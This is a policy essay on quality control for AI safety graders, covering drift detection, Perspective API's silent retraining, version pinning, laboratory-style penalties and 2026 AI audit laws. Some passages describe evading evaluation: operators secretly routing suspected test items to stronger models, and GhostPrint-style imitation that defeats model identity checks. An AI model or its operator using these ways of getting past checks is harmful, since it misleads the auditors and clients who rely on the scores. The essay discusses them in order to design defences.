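Between rounds, medical laboratories check for changes by testing control material alongside patients' samples. Staff plot each control result on a Levey-Jennings chart, which has a line at the expected value and lines at one, two and three standard deviations above and below it. They calculate the standard deviation from measurements of the control taken on many days while the method is working properly.

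Take a glucose control with an expected value of 100 milligrams per decilitre and a standard deviation of 2. A result of 104.5 is more than two standard deviations too high, but with one control a day, chance alone will produce a result that far out about 17 times a year. In 1981 James Westgard and colleagues published a set of rules that treat such a result as a warning and look for a clearer pattern before rejecting a run:

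| Rule | Signal | Usual cause | Chance if nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3s | One result more than 3 standard deviations out | A shift or more scatter | 0.27% |
| 2-2s | Two in a row more than 2 out, on the same side | A shift | 0.10% |
| R-4s | In one run, one result more than 2 above and another more than 2 below | More scatter | 0.10% |
| 4-1s | Four in a row more than 1 out, on the same side | A shift | 0.13% |
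| 10-x | Ten in a row on the same side of the expected value | A shift | 0.20% |

The rules about several results in a row detect small shifts that a single result would rarely reveal. If the analyser starts to read 3 milligrams too high, any one result has only a 7% chance of crossing the outermost line, but the next ten results have a 50% chance of all being above 100.

### A control chart for a grader

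A control set is a fixed set of texts with recorded human labels that someone sends to the grader every day. The operator could run one before releasing a new version and delay the release if the results were outside the expected range. The organiser could run another on behalf of all clients. Unlike most test items, control items must go to the same operator repeatedly, so the operator could learn to recognise them. Control sets are therefore best at detecting changes that nobody is trying to hide.

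The limits on the chart depend on how much the verdicts vary when nothing has changed. Verdicts can vary because servers process requests in batches, and batch size can slightly alter a language model's calculations. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran identical prompts three to five times and found that some answers passed every check in one run and failed in another. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change to the infrastructure, but they made too few runs to rule out chance.

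In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses a "null test" to measure how much a model's answers vary when the model hasn't changed. The test compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, so any difference between them is noise. For a grader, the organiser could run the control set several times a day for a few weeks, since server load also varies with the time of day.

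The textbook formula for charting a percentage would set the limits much too wide. For example, a control set might have 400 texts, of which the grader flags 200 on an average day. It always gives the same verdict on 380 of them, while the other 20 are close to its threshold and get flagged about half the time. The daily count then has a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.2, so a count below 193 or above 207 is a clear signal. The textbook formula assumes 400 new texts every day, so it gives a standard deviation of 10 and limits of 170 and 230. If an update made the grader miss 15 more harmful texts, the average count would fall to 185, which is outside the first limits but well within the textbook ones.

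The total number of flagged texts could also stay level while the grader got worse. If the grader missed ten more harmful texts and wrongly flagged ten more harmless ones, it would still flag 200. The organiser should therefore chart sensitivity and specificity separately and list the texts whose verdicts changed. The list can show, for example, that all the new errors are in one language.

A client who monitors a grader's confidence scores instead of paying for labels may miss a serious decline in its performance. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of monitoring on a toxicity classifier that worked from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. They distorted the embeddings slightly to imitate an update to the language model. The area under the classifier's ROC curve fell from about 0.85 to 0.50,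 no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, which would have given a client little reason to suspect that the verdicts had become worthless. Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may have different effects.

### How Perspective changed

Perspective, the toxicity service of Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, is the best-documented case of a grader that changed while in use. It scores a text from 0 to 1 on how likely readers are to see it as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that would make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

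AI developers then adopted Perspective API for a different purpose. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), a Jigsaw engineering manager says Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used it to evaluate their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 research papers that used or studied the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

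Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without letting users stay on an old version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset of about 100,000 sentence beginnings (prompts) used to test whether a language model continues them in a toxic way. The published scores dated from before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 for toxicity had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Their text gives this as a 49% reduction, which later papers repeat, but the counts in their table give 46%.

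The dataset's creators had chosen 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. After rescoring, only 5,228 were left in the most toxic quarter.

Many of the changes were improvements. The older version gave "Are you developing an IoT product" a score of 0.78, and the newer one gave it 0.02. A sentence beginning about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The newer version also newly classified 232 prompts as toxic, and those whose scores rose most tended to contain swear words or slurs that the older version had missed. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model, since it was making obvious mistakes and abusive language changes over time. But research suffered because researchers unknowingly compared scores from different versions.

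Pozzobon and colleagues found this problem in HELM, a benchmark whose maintainers keep adding new models. HELM had stored each model's answers and the toxicity scores they received when the model was tested. In April 2023, less than six months after the benchmark's release, the researchers rescored the answers of all 37 models. The share of toxic answers changed for only 13 models, but 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell three places although its score did not change. The least toxic models, near the top of the table, hardly moved.

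Research on making models less toxic had the same problem. The paper introducing one technique, UDDIA, copied its rivals' scores from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything only a few months after UDDIA's publication, its main toxicity measure fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but its standing relative to some of its rivals got worse. UDDIA had probably benefited in the original comparison from a newer and more lenient grader. The researchers found no announcement from Jigsaw explaining such a large change. Jigsaw had a mailing group for updates but said it could not notify users of every one.

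They advise researchers to publish their models' answers and the date of scoring, and to rescore old answers before comparing them with new ones. Maintainers of a growing benchmark should keep a control set and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, they should rescore every earlier model, and mark or remove any that they cannot rescore. This would have protected HELM's ranking. However, if the control set contains only old scores from the service, it can reveal that the grader has changed, but human labels are needed to tell whether it has got better or worse.

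Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that the company will not help users move to another service. After that date, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore old texts or score a new model's answers. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores from one late version of Perspective for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can compare future classifiers with that version.

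Hartmann and colleagues conclude, above all, that researchers should build and govern their own measuring tools. Their ten requirements include a citable version for every result, independence from the systems being measured, and funding from several institutions so that no single one can end the service by leaving. They also warn that OpenAI's moderation service could repeat the problem, because clients use the name "omni-moderation-latest" and OpenAI can change the model behind it. The closure gives a proficiency scheme a reason to keep the texts and human labels from every round, because they can be used to test a successor, unlike a discontinued grader's scores.

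### Telling a changed grader from changed texts

A client usually sees a change first in its own figures. If the share of flagged messages on a forum rises from 1% to 2%, the users may be behaving worse or the grader's operator may have lowered a threshold. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a method for telling these causes apart. It was designed for companies that use one AI model, the judge, to score the answers of another, the system, and need to know which of the two has changed when the scores fall.

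The method adds a control set with human labels that never change. At regular intervals the current judge scores a randomly chosen control item, and Li calculates its distance from the human label:

gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

Scores and labels run from 0 to 1, and the gap between them is scaled so that 0.5 means the judge's score matches the human label. A lower gap means the judge was harsher than the people. Before monitoring starts, Li calculates the average gap over the whole control set as a baseline. A decline in the system being graded cannot affect this average, because the control set contains none of the system's new answers, so if the average moves, the judge must have changed.

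For a grader, a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0. The gap is then 0.5 for a correct verdict, 0 for a missed harmful text and 1 for a false alarm. Misses and false alarms cancel out in the average, so the harmful and harmless items again need separate monitoring.

The next step is to decide when the gap has moved too far to be chance. Li treats this as a series of fair bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. The evidence starts at 1, and each control verdict multiplies it by

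1 + λ × (baseline gap − new gap)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. This version looks for a fall in the gap, and a second version with the sign reversed looks for a rise. Consider only the harmful control items, for a grader that misses 10% of them. The baseline gap is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45. If λ is 1, each item the grader catches multiplies the evidence by 0.95, and each one it misses multiplies it by 1.45. While the grader still misses 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1.45 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow.

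By a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939, if the grader has not changed, the chance that such evidence will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring continues. The client can therefore check the evidence after every verdict and raise the alarm at 20, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm overall. If the grader begins to miss 30% of harmful items, the evidence will typically reach 20 after about 40 harmful items. If it misses 15%, that takes about 250.

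The common alternative is to compare the latest scores with the baseline after every new result and raise an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. But 5% is the false-alarm rate for a single comparison, and twenty independent comparisons would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. In Li's experiments, this rolling test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

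The last part of the method combines the control alarm with an ordinary alarm for falling scores on the system's answers:

- If neither alarm goes off, Li's rule reports no change.
- If the control alarm goes off before the ordinary one, or within a set waiting period after it, the rule attributes the change to the judge.
- If the ordinary alarm goes off and the waiting period ends without a control alarm, the rule attributes the change to the system.

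The waiting period is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the scores on the system's answers, so it may set off the ordinary alarm first.

Li tested the method on chatbot answers and summaries that already had human ratings. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items, with any change introduced at item 300. After every fifth item, the judge rescored one of 200 control items. One change replaced the judge, a Google Gemini model, with a different Gemini version that gave slightly higher scores. Another kept the same model but gave it a stricter scoring prompt.

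| Test | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New version, change detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, change attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| No change, false control alarm with Li's method | 3% | 3% |
| No change, false alarm with the rolling test | 75% | 67% |

The first two rows look slightly better than they are. The 60 detections on chatbot answers probably include two alarms that went off before the change, because a stricter count elsewhere in the paper gives 97%. With the new version, the rule could not have attributed the change to the system, because the ordinary alarm reacts only to falling scores and this judge gave higher ones, so the stricter prompt is the real test of attribution. In half of those 120 runs, the system had also got worse, and "judge" is still the correct answer under the rule. A company that acted on that answer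 would have to fix the judge and then check the system again.

The method's accuracy depended heavily on the size of the control set. When Li used only 50 control items and rescored one every 20 positions, the method detected the new version in 4 of 60 runs. With a larger, simulated change to the judge, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs. A client with a control set that small could withdraw a good model as a result.

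These experiments measured general qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, not safety, and all the judges were Gemini models. The detection rates may not carry over to safety graders, particularly because a yes-or-no verdict contains less information than a score on a scale. The method also assumes that the human labels stay correct, but a policy change may make some of them wrong. Still, the method would be cheap to try. At the $0.00156 per verdict that Li calculated for the stronger judge, scoring 400 control texts every day would cost about $230 a year. Having ten people label those texts, at a minute each and $12 an hour, would cost about $800.

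### Testing whether it is still the same model

A control set measures how a change has affected the verdicts. Other tests check for any change in the model and can often find one with far fewer requests.

Chauvin and colleagues detect changes using prompts for which a model has two almost equally likely first words. At the minimum randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it gives sometimes one word and sometimes the other. A very small change to the model is enough to break the tie, so that only one word appears. To find such prompts, the researchers send many short ones three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They sample the answers 50 times as a reference, then check five prompts three times each at every later test. An unchanged model that picks each word half the time has a one in four chance of giving the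 same word three times in a row, and about a one in 1,000 chance of doing so on all five prompts.

The researchers selected 53 commercially hosted models, checked them daily for 23 days, and found lasting changes in eight. One host, Together AI, confirmed one of these in its changelog, which shows that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. Hourly checks would cost an average of about $0.52 a year per model. The method needs suitable prompts, which the researchers found for only 78% of the 131 services they searched.

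The same idea can be adapted to a moderation service, which does not return free text. A small change to the grader is most likely to flip its verdicts on texts close to its threshold, so an organiser could check a few dozen such texts every hour. If the service returns scores, these would show a change even sooner. However, the test may react to changes that make no practical difference. In experiments on open models, it could often detect a single step of additional training. The organiser should therefore respond to an alarm by running the full control set, which can show whether clients need to do anything.

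Another group of tests checks whether a host is serving the model it claims to. These suit guard models with published weights, because the organiser can run its own copy for comparison. Honest hosts run the same model with different hardware and settings, so their outputs are not identical. One of the newest tests, from *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), allows for these differences. It met its standard for false alarms on all 26 ordinary honest services in the study. With a few hundred requests, it could also detect a host that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. Each check cost a few cents in requests and took a few minutes of computing on the tester's own hardware.

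That method would not work for a moderation service whose model is secret, since there is no copy to compare it with. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of companies that resell access to AI models, describes methods that match answers to stored profiles of known models. These methods can recognise only models that somebody has profiled. The study also mentions GhostPrint, a technique that trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's profile. So identity tests are much better at finding careless or undisclosed changes than at catching a host that knows the test and is determined to pass it.

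### Version pinning and change notices

Much of this checking would be unnecessary if operators offered version pinning, which lets clients choose a dated version and stay on it. Researchers could then score all the models in a benchmark with the same grader, and an organiser could state which version received a score. Clients could also test a new version before adopting it. Chishti and colleagues propose that clients write down their minimum requirements for each kind of risk and switch only if the new version meets them all.

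A hosted model does not always stay the same when its name does. According to Google's changelog for developers, the company has retired gemini-3.5-flash and automatically sends requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash. Li used gemini-3.6-flash as the new version of the judge, so anyone who repeats the experiment through that service today will get a different judge under the same name. On Google's cloud platform, a request for a retired model typically returns an error instead. For a grader whose verdicts feed into benchmarks, an error is safer than a silent substitution because the client can't miss it, though it may interrupt the client's service.

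Even when a client uses a dated model version, other parts of the service may change. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 69,600 times across six OpenAI model names from March to May 2026, and recorded the code in each reply that identifies the configuration behind it. The four dated names returned between 37 and 163 different codes each. OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, so the differences may reflect hardware or server software that has no effect on the answers, rather than changes to the models. Either way, a client cannot use the code to confirm that everything has stayed the same.

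Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger guarantee, in which the operator runs the model on secure hardware that signs each answer along with a record of the exact configuration. Any change to the configuration would change the record. This requires the operator's cooperation and equipment that is not yet in place for commercial-scale AI services. As a simpler first step, an organiser could ask the operator to include a version number in every reply and change it whenever the model, instructions, threshold or policy changes.

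Change notices help clients plan. A useful notice would include the time of the change, the affected parts of the service, and the sensitivity and specificity of both versions on the same control set. It would also include whether every client gets the change at once, because operators sometimes introduce updates by region or account type. Without this information, a client who sends a control set from a single account could miss a change that affects most other clients.

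Pinning also has a drawback, because an old version keeps its mistakes. A client who had stayed on the 2020 version of Perspective would still be flagging questions about IoT products, and would miss newer forms of abuse. Operators also have good reason to withdraw a version quickly if people have found an easy way to exploit it. A reasonable compromise is for the operator to run both versions for a fixed period, such as three months, with an exception for urgent security fixes. During that time, benchmark maintainers could rescore their stored answers with the new version, and clients could adjust their thresholds.

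## Accreditation and penalties

A low score or a change notice protects only the clients who act on it. For US medical laboratories, CMS can act on the clients' behalf. It can fine a laboratory that keeps failing, stop payments to it or revoke the certificate it needs to operate. Graders have no such certificate. The usual way to create one is accreditation, in which an outside body formally recognises that an organisation meets stated requirements and can later withdraw that recognition.

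### From extra training to loss of the certificate

After any failed round, a laboratory must train its staff, get the technical help it needs to correct the fault, and keep a record of this for two years. Penalties begin only when its performance counts as "unsuccessful", which takes at least two failed rounds. The first time this happens, the regulations in eCFR let CMS order training or technical assistance instead of a penalty. CMS cannot do this if patients are in immediate danger, if the laboratory cannot show that it has taken steps to correct the problem, or if it has a poor compliance record.

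The penalties themselves, roughly from mildest to most severe, are these:

| Penalty | Effect |
|---|---|
| Directed plan of correction | CMS orders specific corrections by set dates |
| Onsite monitoring | State staff check the corrections, at the laboratory's expense |
| Fine | $50 to $3,000 per day or violation, or $3,050 to $10,000 if patients are in immediate danger, before inflation adjustments |
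| Suspension of Medicare payments | The federal insurance programme for older people stops paying for some or all of the laboratory's tests |
| Limited certificate | The laboratory must stop testing in one specialty but may continue in others |
| Suspended or revoked certificate | The laboratory must stop testing patients' specimens, and CMS also cancels its Medicare approval |

CMS does not have to apply the penalties in order. It considers the danger to patients, how long the problem has lasted and the laboratory's record. If a laboratory leaves a serious deficiency uncorrected for 12 months, CMS must cancel its Medicare approval.

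An appeal delays some of these penalties but not others. CMS usually has to wait for an administrative law judge to uphold its decision before it can suspend, limit or revoke a certificate. But it can cancel a laboratory's Medicare approval after 15 days' notice, even while a hearing is pending, so the laboratory can lose Medicare's business well before it loses permission to operate.

A suspension lasts at least six months, and a laboratory must pass two rounds in a row to return. According to CMS, a laboratory may keep its Medicare payments if it voluntarily stops running the test it failed, tells the state before a penalty letter arrives, and then passes two rounds in a row.

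CMS also notifies the public whenever it suspends, limits or revokes a certificate, and publishes an annual list of penalised laboratories with the reasons. In serious cases it can require a laboratory to provide a list of its clients within 10 days, and can write to them about the problem.

### Whether compulsory testing has improved laboratories

Laboratory results seem to have improved a lot since the first survey in the 1940s, but the tests and instruments have also changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to compulsory testing.

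The current rules applied to laboratories that were already regulated 16 months before they applied to the rest. Comparing the two groups during that period might show some effect of compulsion, but it would be a poor experiment because the first group had already been subject to older rules.

In the blood lead study, certified laboratories that took part in regular open testing still did much worse on blind samples, which is a reason to doubt that compulsory testing improves routine work. It may still have improved theirs, since the study had no comparison group of exempt laboratories. Penalties also give laboratories more reason to take special care with test samples, so a rise in open scores after penalties are introduced would be weak evidence that routine work had improved.

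A grader scheme could learn more about whether penalties work by introducing them gradually. The organiser could measure blind sensitivity in every harm category for a year, then apply penalties in a randomly chosen half of the categories. If sensitivity rose more in that half, the penalties probably helped. The organiser would also need to check that sensitivity had not fallen in the other half, because operators might move effort from those categories to the penalised ones.

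### Why referral cost laboratories their certificates

Referral, or sending a test sample to another laboratory, defeats the purpose of the test because the score may reflect the second laboratory's work while patients still get their results from the first. Referral is also easy because no outside supervisor watches laboratories test the samples, as National Lab Reporter's *CMS Divides PT Sanctions Into 3 Categories, Limits Reach of Ban* (2015) explains.

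Under the law, a laboratory that intentionally referred a test sample to another laboratory lost its certificate for at least a year, and its owner was banned for two years. CMS interpreted "intentional" to mean that staff had meant to send the sample, whatever their reason. A laboratory that routinely sent positive HIV screens elsewhere for confirmation could therefore lose its certificate for treating a test sample like a patient's. The rules still forbid sending test samples out for confirmation, and staff must mark the form "would refer" instead.

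In 2012 the Taking Essential Steps for Testing Act, or TEST Act, allowed CMS to use milder penalties. A 2014 rule then created three tiers:

| What the laboratory did | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Reported another laboratory's result as its own, or referred samples repeatedly | Certificate revoked and owner banned for at least a year, with a possible fine |
| Received another laboratory's result before the deadline but reported its own | Certificate suspended or limited for less than a year, a fine and a corrective plan |
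| Sent a sample away but received no result before the deadline | A fine and a corrective plan |

The middle tier is severe because a laboratory that has seen another's result can check its own answer and change it. For the mildest tier, National Lab Reporter gives the example of a courier who mistakenly picks up test samples along with patients' specimens. The staff notice and tell the receiving laboratory to discard the test samples. Under the old policy, that mistake risked the harshest penalty. Another 2014 change treats a first referral for routine follow-up testing as improper but not intentional if staff followed proper written procedures.

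CMS estimated that losing a certificate had cost laboratories an average of $578,000, compared with about $150,000 for the milder penalties. It expected only about six cases a year to qualify for the milder penalties under the reform.

### Referral by a grader's operator

The complete ban would not work for graders. A laboratory's certificate covers its own work, but a grader's client pays for the final verdict, whichever models or people the operator uses to reach it. If a fast classifier passes every doubtful text to a slower model, it should do the same with doubtful test items, because testing the classifier alone would not measure the service that clients receive.

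For graders, referral is better defined as sending a known or suspected test item to a model or person that would not have judged the same text from an ordinary client. An operator commits referral if it routes a test account to its strongest model, or if its staff read suspected test items before the grader answers. Sending a random 1% of all clients' texts to human reviewers is not referral, even if a few of those texts are test items.

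With this definition, the laboratory penalty tiers apply to graders fairly easily. An operator that returned the stronger model's verdicts as its grader's own would lose accreditation for at least a year. One that consulted the stronger model but returned its grader's original verdicts would lose it for a shorter time. A routing mistake, such as accidentally including every test account in a trial of a new model, would lead only to a corrective plan if the operator reported it before the round closed.

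Proving referral would be harder than in medicine. A gap between open and blind scores suggests special treatment but does not show who arranged it or whether it was deliberate. The accreditor should therefore require operators to record which model judged each text and whether a person saw it, and to keep the records for two years. It could then check whether test items followed the same route as ordinary texts. An operator could falsify the records, so the scheme would also need a way for employees to report cheating.

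As a further safeguard, a laboratory that receives another laboratory's test sample must report it. A company that hosts models for several operators could make a similar promise and search its records for test items after the organiser reveals them. This would not help if the operator ran the stronger model itself.

### A ladder of penalties for graders

A grader scheme could use four steps:

| Step | When it applies | What happens |
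|---|---|---|
| Public notice | After one failed round | The organiser publishes the failure and the operator tells every client |
| Corrective plan | If the operator cannot show within 30 days that it has fixed the fault | The accreditor sets a deadline for the repair and for a review of earlier verdicts |
| Suspension for one harm category | If the grader falls below the minimum in that category and fails a larger follow-up test | The grader keeps its accreditation for other categories |
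| Loss of accredited status | After repeated overall failure, an uncorrected fault or deliberate referral | The operator may no longer describe the grader as accredited |

Public notice comes earlier for graders than for laboratories. The organiser would publish the scores anyway, and a client may be able to switch graders with a small change to its software. The operator also has a contact address for every account, so it could notify clients the same day.

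The follow-up test is necessary because an ordinary round contains few items in each category. With 33 harmful items and a minimum of 23, a grader that catches only 70% would reach the minimum about 60% of the time. A grader that falls just short could be much better or worse than its score. Another 200 items would give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is enough to tell 70% from 90%.

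A suspended laboratory has to stop testing, but a private accreditor cannot switch off part of a grader. A service that lost its accreditation for self-harm would still return a flag for that category, and many clients' software would keep using the flag without anyone having read the suspension notice. The accreditor could require every reply to include the current accreditation status of each category, so that a client's software could send texts to a human reviewer or a second grader for any suspended category.

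Suspension may do more harm than good if the client has no alternative. If a client turns off a grader that catches 75% of harmful messages and checks nothing, it will miss all of them instead of a quarter. CMS faces a similar problem when it bans a laboratory's owner, and it can exempt the owner's other laboratories if they played no part in the offence and closing them would put patients at risk. Before suspending a grader, an accreditor should check whether clients can get a better service in the same language.

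To regain its status, the grader should have to pass two rounds in a row with new items, as laboratories do. In the earlier example of a 430-item round, a grader that catches 90% of harmful texts has about a 5% chance of passing. If it could take a new test every month and needed only one pass, it would have a 46% chance of passing within a year without improving. Requiring two consecutive passes lowers that chance to about 3%.

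### Who could make a penalty matter

Penalties work in medicine because a laboratory needs a certificate to operate and Medicare approval to get paid for many of its patients. A daily fine of $3,000 adds up to about $1.1 million a year, which could ruin a small laboratory but would have little effect on the largest AI companies. For graders, exclusion from business would be a stronger penalty than a fine.

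Public procurement is the closest equivalent to Medicare. A government department that buys chatbots could require in its contracts that safety results come only from accredited graders, without waiting for a general law. This condition would have little effect on operators that don't sell to government, either directly or through other companies.

Benchmark maintainers could act even sooner by refusing new scores from a grader that had lost its accreditation, or by marking them as unverified. Developers who wanted a place on the benchmark would then have to use another grader. Enforcing this would take almost no effort, but it would not affect a company that grades its own model and publishes the result in its safety report.

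A regulator could require that company to use an accredited grader for any safety claim the law obliges it to make. Courts could also treat a developer's use of an accredited grader as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. California considered a similar arrangement for certified AI models before choosing a weaker one.

### Rules for AI evaluators in December 2026

The new rules and proposals mostly cover the people and organisations that evaluate AI, not the graders they use. But equally qualified auditors who are careful and honest can still reach opposite conclusions if their graders differ. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 12% of prompts and the limit is 10%. One auditor's grader catches 60% of harmful answers and another's catches 95%, and both wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. The first auditor reports a rate of about 9% and passes the model, while the second reports about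 13% and fails it.

California's legislature passed SB 813 on 30 August 2026 (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it and a second bill, AB 1405, on 9 September (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is voluntary for AI companies, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill.

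*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant has expert staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Applicants must also describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use, but the law does not require anyone to test them. Because the law lists only minimum criteria and tells the agency to revise them as practice develops, the agency could probably require, without a new law, that applicants use graders that have passed proficiency testing.

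CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes earlier versions of the bill, which would have let private bodies certify AI models and withdraw the certificate. A developer sued over an injury would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if its model was certified at the time. The final law has no such presumption. A court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive.

AB 1405 is stricter about who may conduct audits. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits, which examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not punish employees for protected whistleblowing. A violation can lead to removal from the register and referral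 to the Attorney General. The summary mentions no test of auditors' tools. An operator that only sells a grader would probably not count as an auditor, but an auditor who used the grader would still have to register.

At the federal level, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms similarly.

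Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define independence or say who is qualified to be an assessor. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assessments, and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. But the gap is real, because one signatory could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both would have kept their promise.

A day before the accord, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a federal body that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to companies. Fees from companies that opted in would finance the system. The proposal includes "minimum benchmarks and standards" for auditors, and a scored test of the auditors' graders would fit among them.

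Professional bodies are also starting to assess AI. Desai describes a joint service from AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, the organisation behind a certificate for AI agents. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. These tests are slightly more frequent than laboratory proficiency testing, but they assess the agents, not the graders, so a faulty grader could misjudge the agents every quarter.

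| Measure | Status | Checks on evaluators | Scored test of their tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, voluntary for AI companies | Expertise and independence | Not required |
| California AB 1405 | Law, compulsory registration of auditors from 2029 | Registration and independence | None in the legislature's summary |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Independence, without a definition | None reported |
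| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | Proposal | Accreditation and neutral assignment | Could form part of the minimum benchmarks |
| AICPA and AIUC service | Announced | Established audit practice | None reported; the technical tests are of AI agents |

More rules are likely. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft dated June 2026, has a part on independent verification. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

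### Cost, capture and lenient assessors

Small operators may not be able to afford accreditation. Desai, who sells assessments, warns that expensive ones would exclude smaller developers. Sharing the test items reduces the cost per operator considerably. The labels for the 5,200-text round described earlier would cost about $10,400, or $1,300 each if eight operators took part. Recruiting clients for blind tests and inspecting routing records would add to this. US laboratories pay fees in 11 bands, based on how many tests they perform and how many specialties they cover. A grader scheme could base its fees on the number of verdicts and harm categories.

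Assessors who depend on AI companies for their income may hesitate to fail them. SB 813 allows a company to pay its assessor at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. But an assessor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The clearinghouse proposal would remove much of this pressure by not letting the company choose its auditor. Favouritism is also harder in a scored round than in a written opinion, because every grader gets the same items and the organiser sets the correct answers beforehand.

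Companies could still influence the test items and the pass mark. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies. Such engineers would bring useful knowledge to a grader scheme, but they should not see unreleased items or vote on the limits for their own companies' products. Government control does not guarantee independence either. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence.

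In the laboratory system, CMS checks accreditors by inspecting a sample of accredited laboratories itself and counting the serious problems that the accreditor should have found. In the regulations' example, inspectors find problems at 60 of 200 laboratories, and the accreditor had reported comparable problems at 22 of those 60. If the problems at the other 38 probably existed when the accreditor visited, the "rate of disparity" is 38 out of 200, or 19%. Accredited laboratories share the cost of these inspections. A second organisation could retest a sample of accredited graders in the same way and publish how often it disagreed with the accreditor.

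Accreditation can also make clients too confident. A client may see "accredited" and not notice that the test covered only English, or a version of the grader that the operator has since replaced. A certificate should name the version, languages and harm categories tested, and expire when the operator makes a substantial change. The abandoned presumption in SB 813 would have made this problem worse if certification had relied on a faulty grader, because an injured person would have had to rebut the presumption in court.

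With several competing schemes, an operator could enter all of them and advertise only the best result. A grader with a 5% chance of passing one round has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. US laboratories cannot do this. A laboratory that joins more than one testing programme must name the one that counts for each test and stay with it for a year before switching. The same rule would work for graders if accreditors shared their lists of participants. Accreditors would also need a common minimum pass mark, or operators would choose the easiest scheme at the start.

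BSA, a trade association for software companies, called a California bill to create a framework for evaluators premature, although it welcomed late amendments that removed a planned standards commission. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to AB 1405 for a similar reason. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told a committee that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust". Both groups represent businesses that might have to pay for audits. OpenAI might also face audits, but it supported the two bills.

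The critics are right that a register cannot show whether an auditor's methods work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes how hard it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Proficiency testing would provide some of the missing evidence, but an accreditor should not attach penalties to categories where experts cannot agree on the answers. It could first apply penalties to explicit threats and other clear cases, and publish results for disputed categories without penalties until the labels are reliable enough to defend in an appeal.

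## Content written to fool the grader

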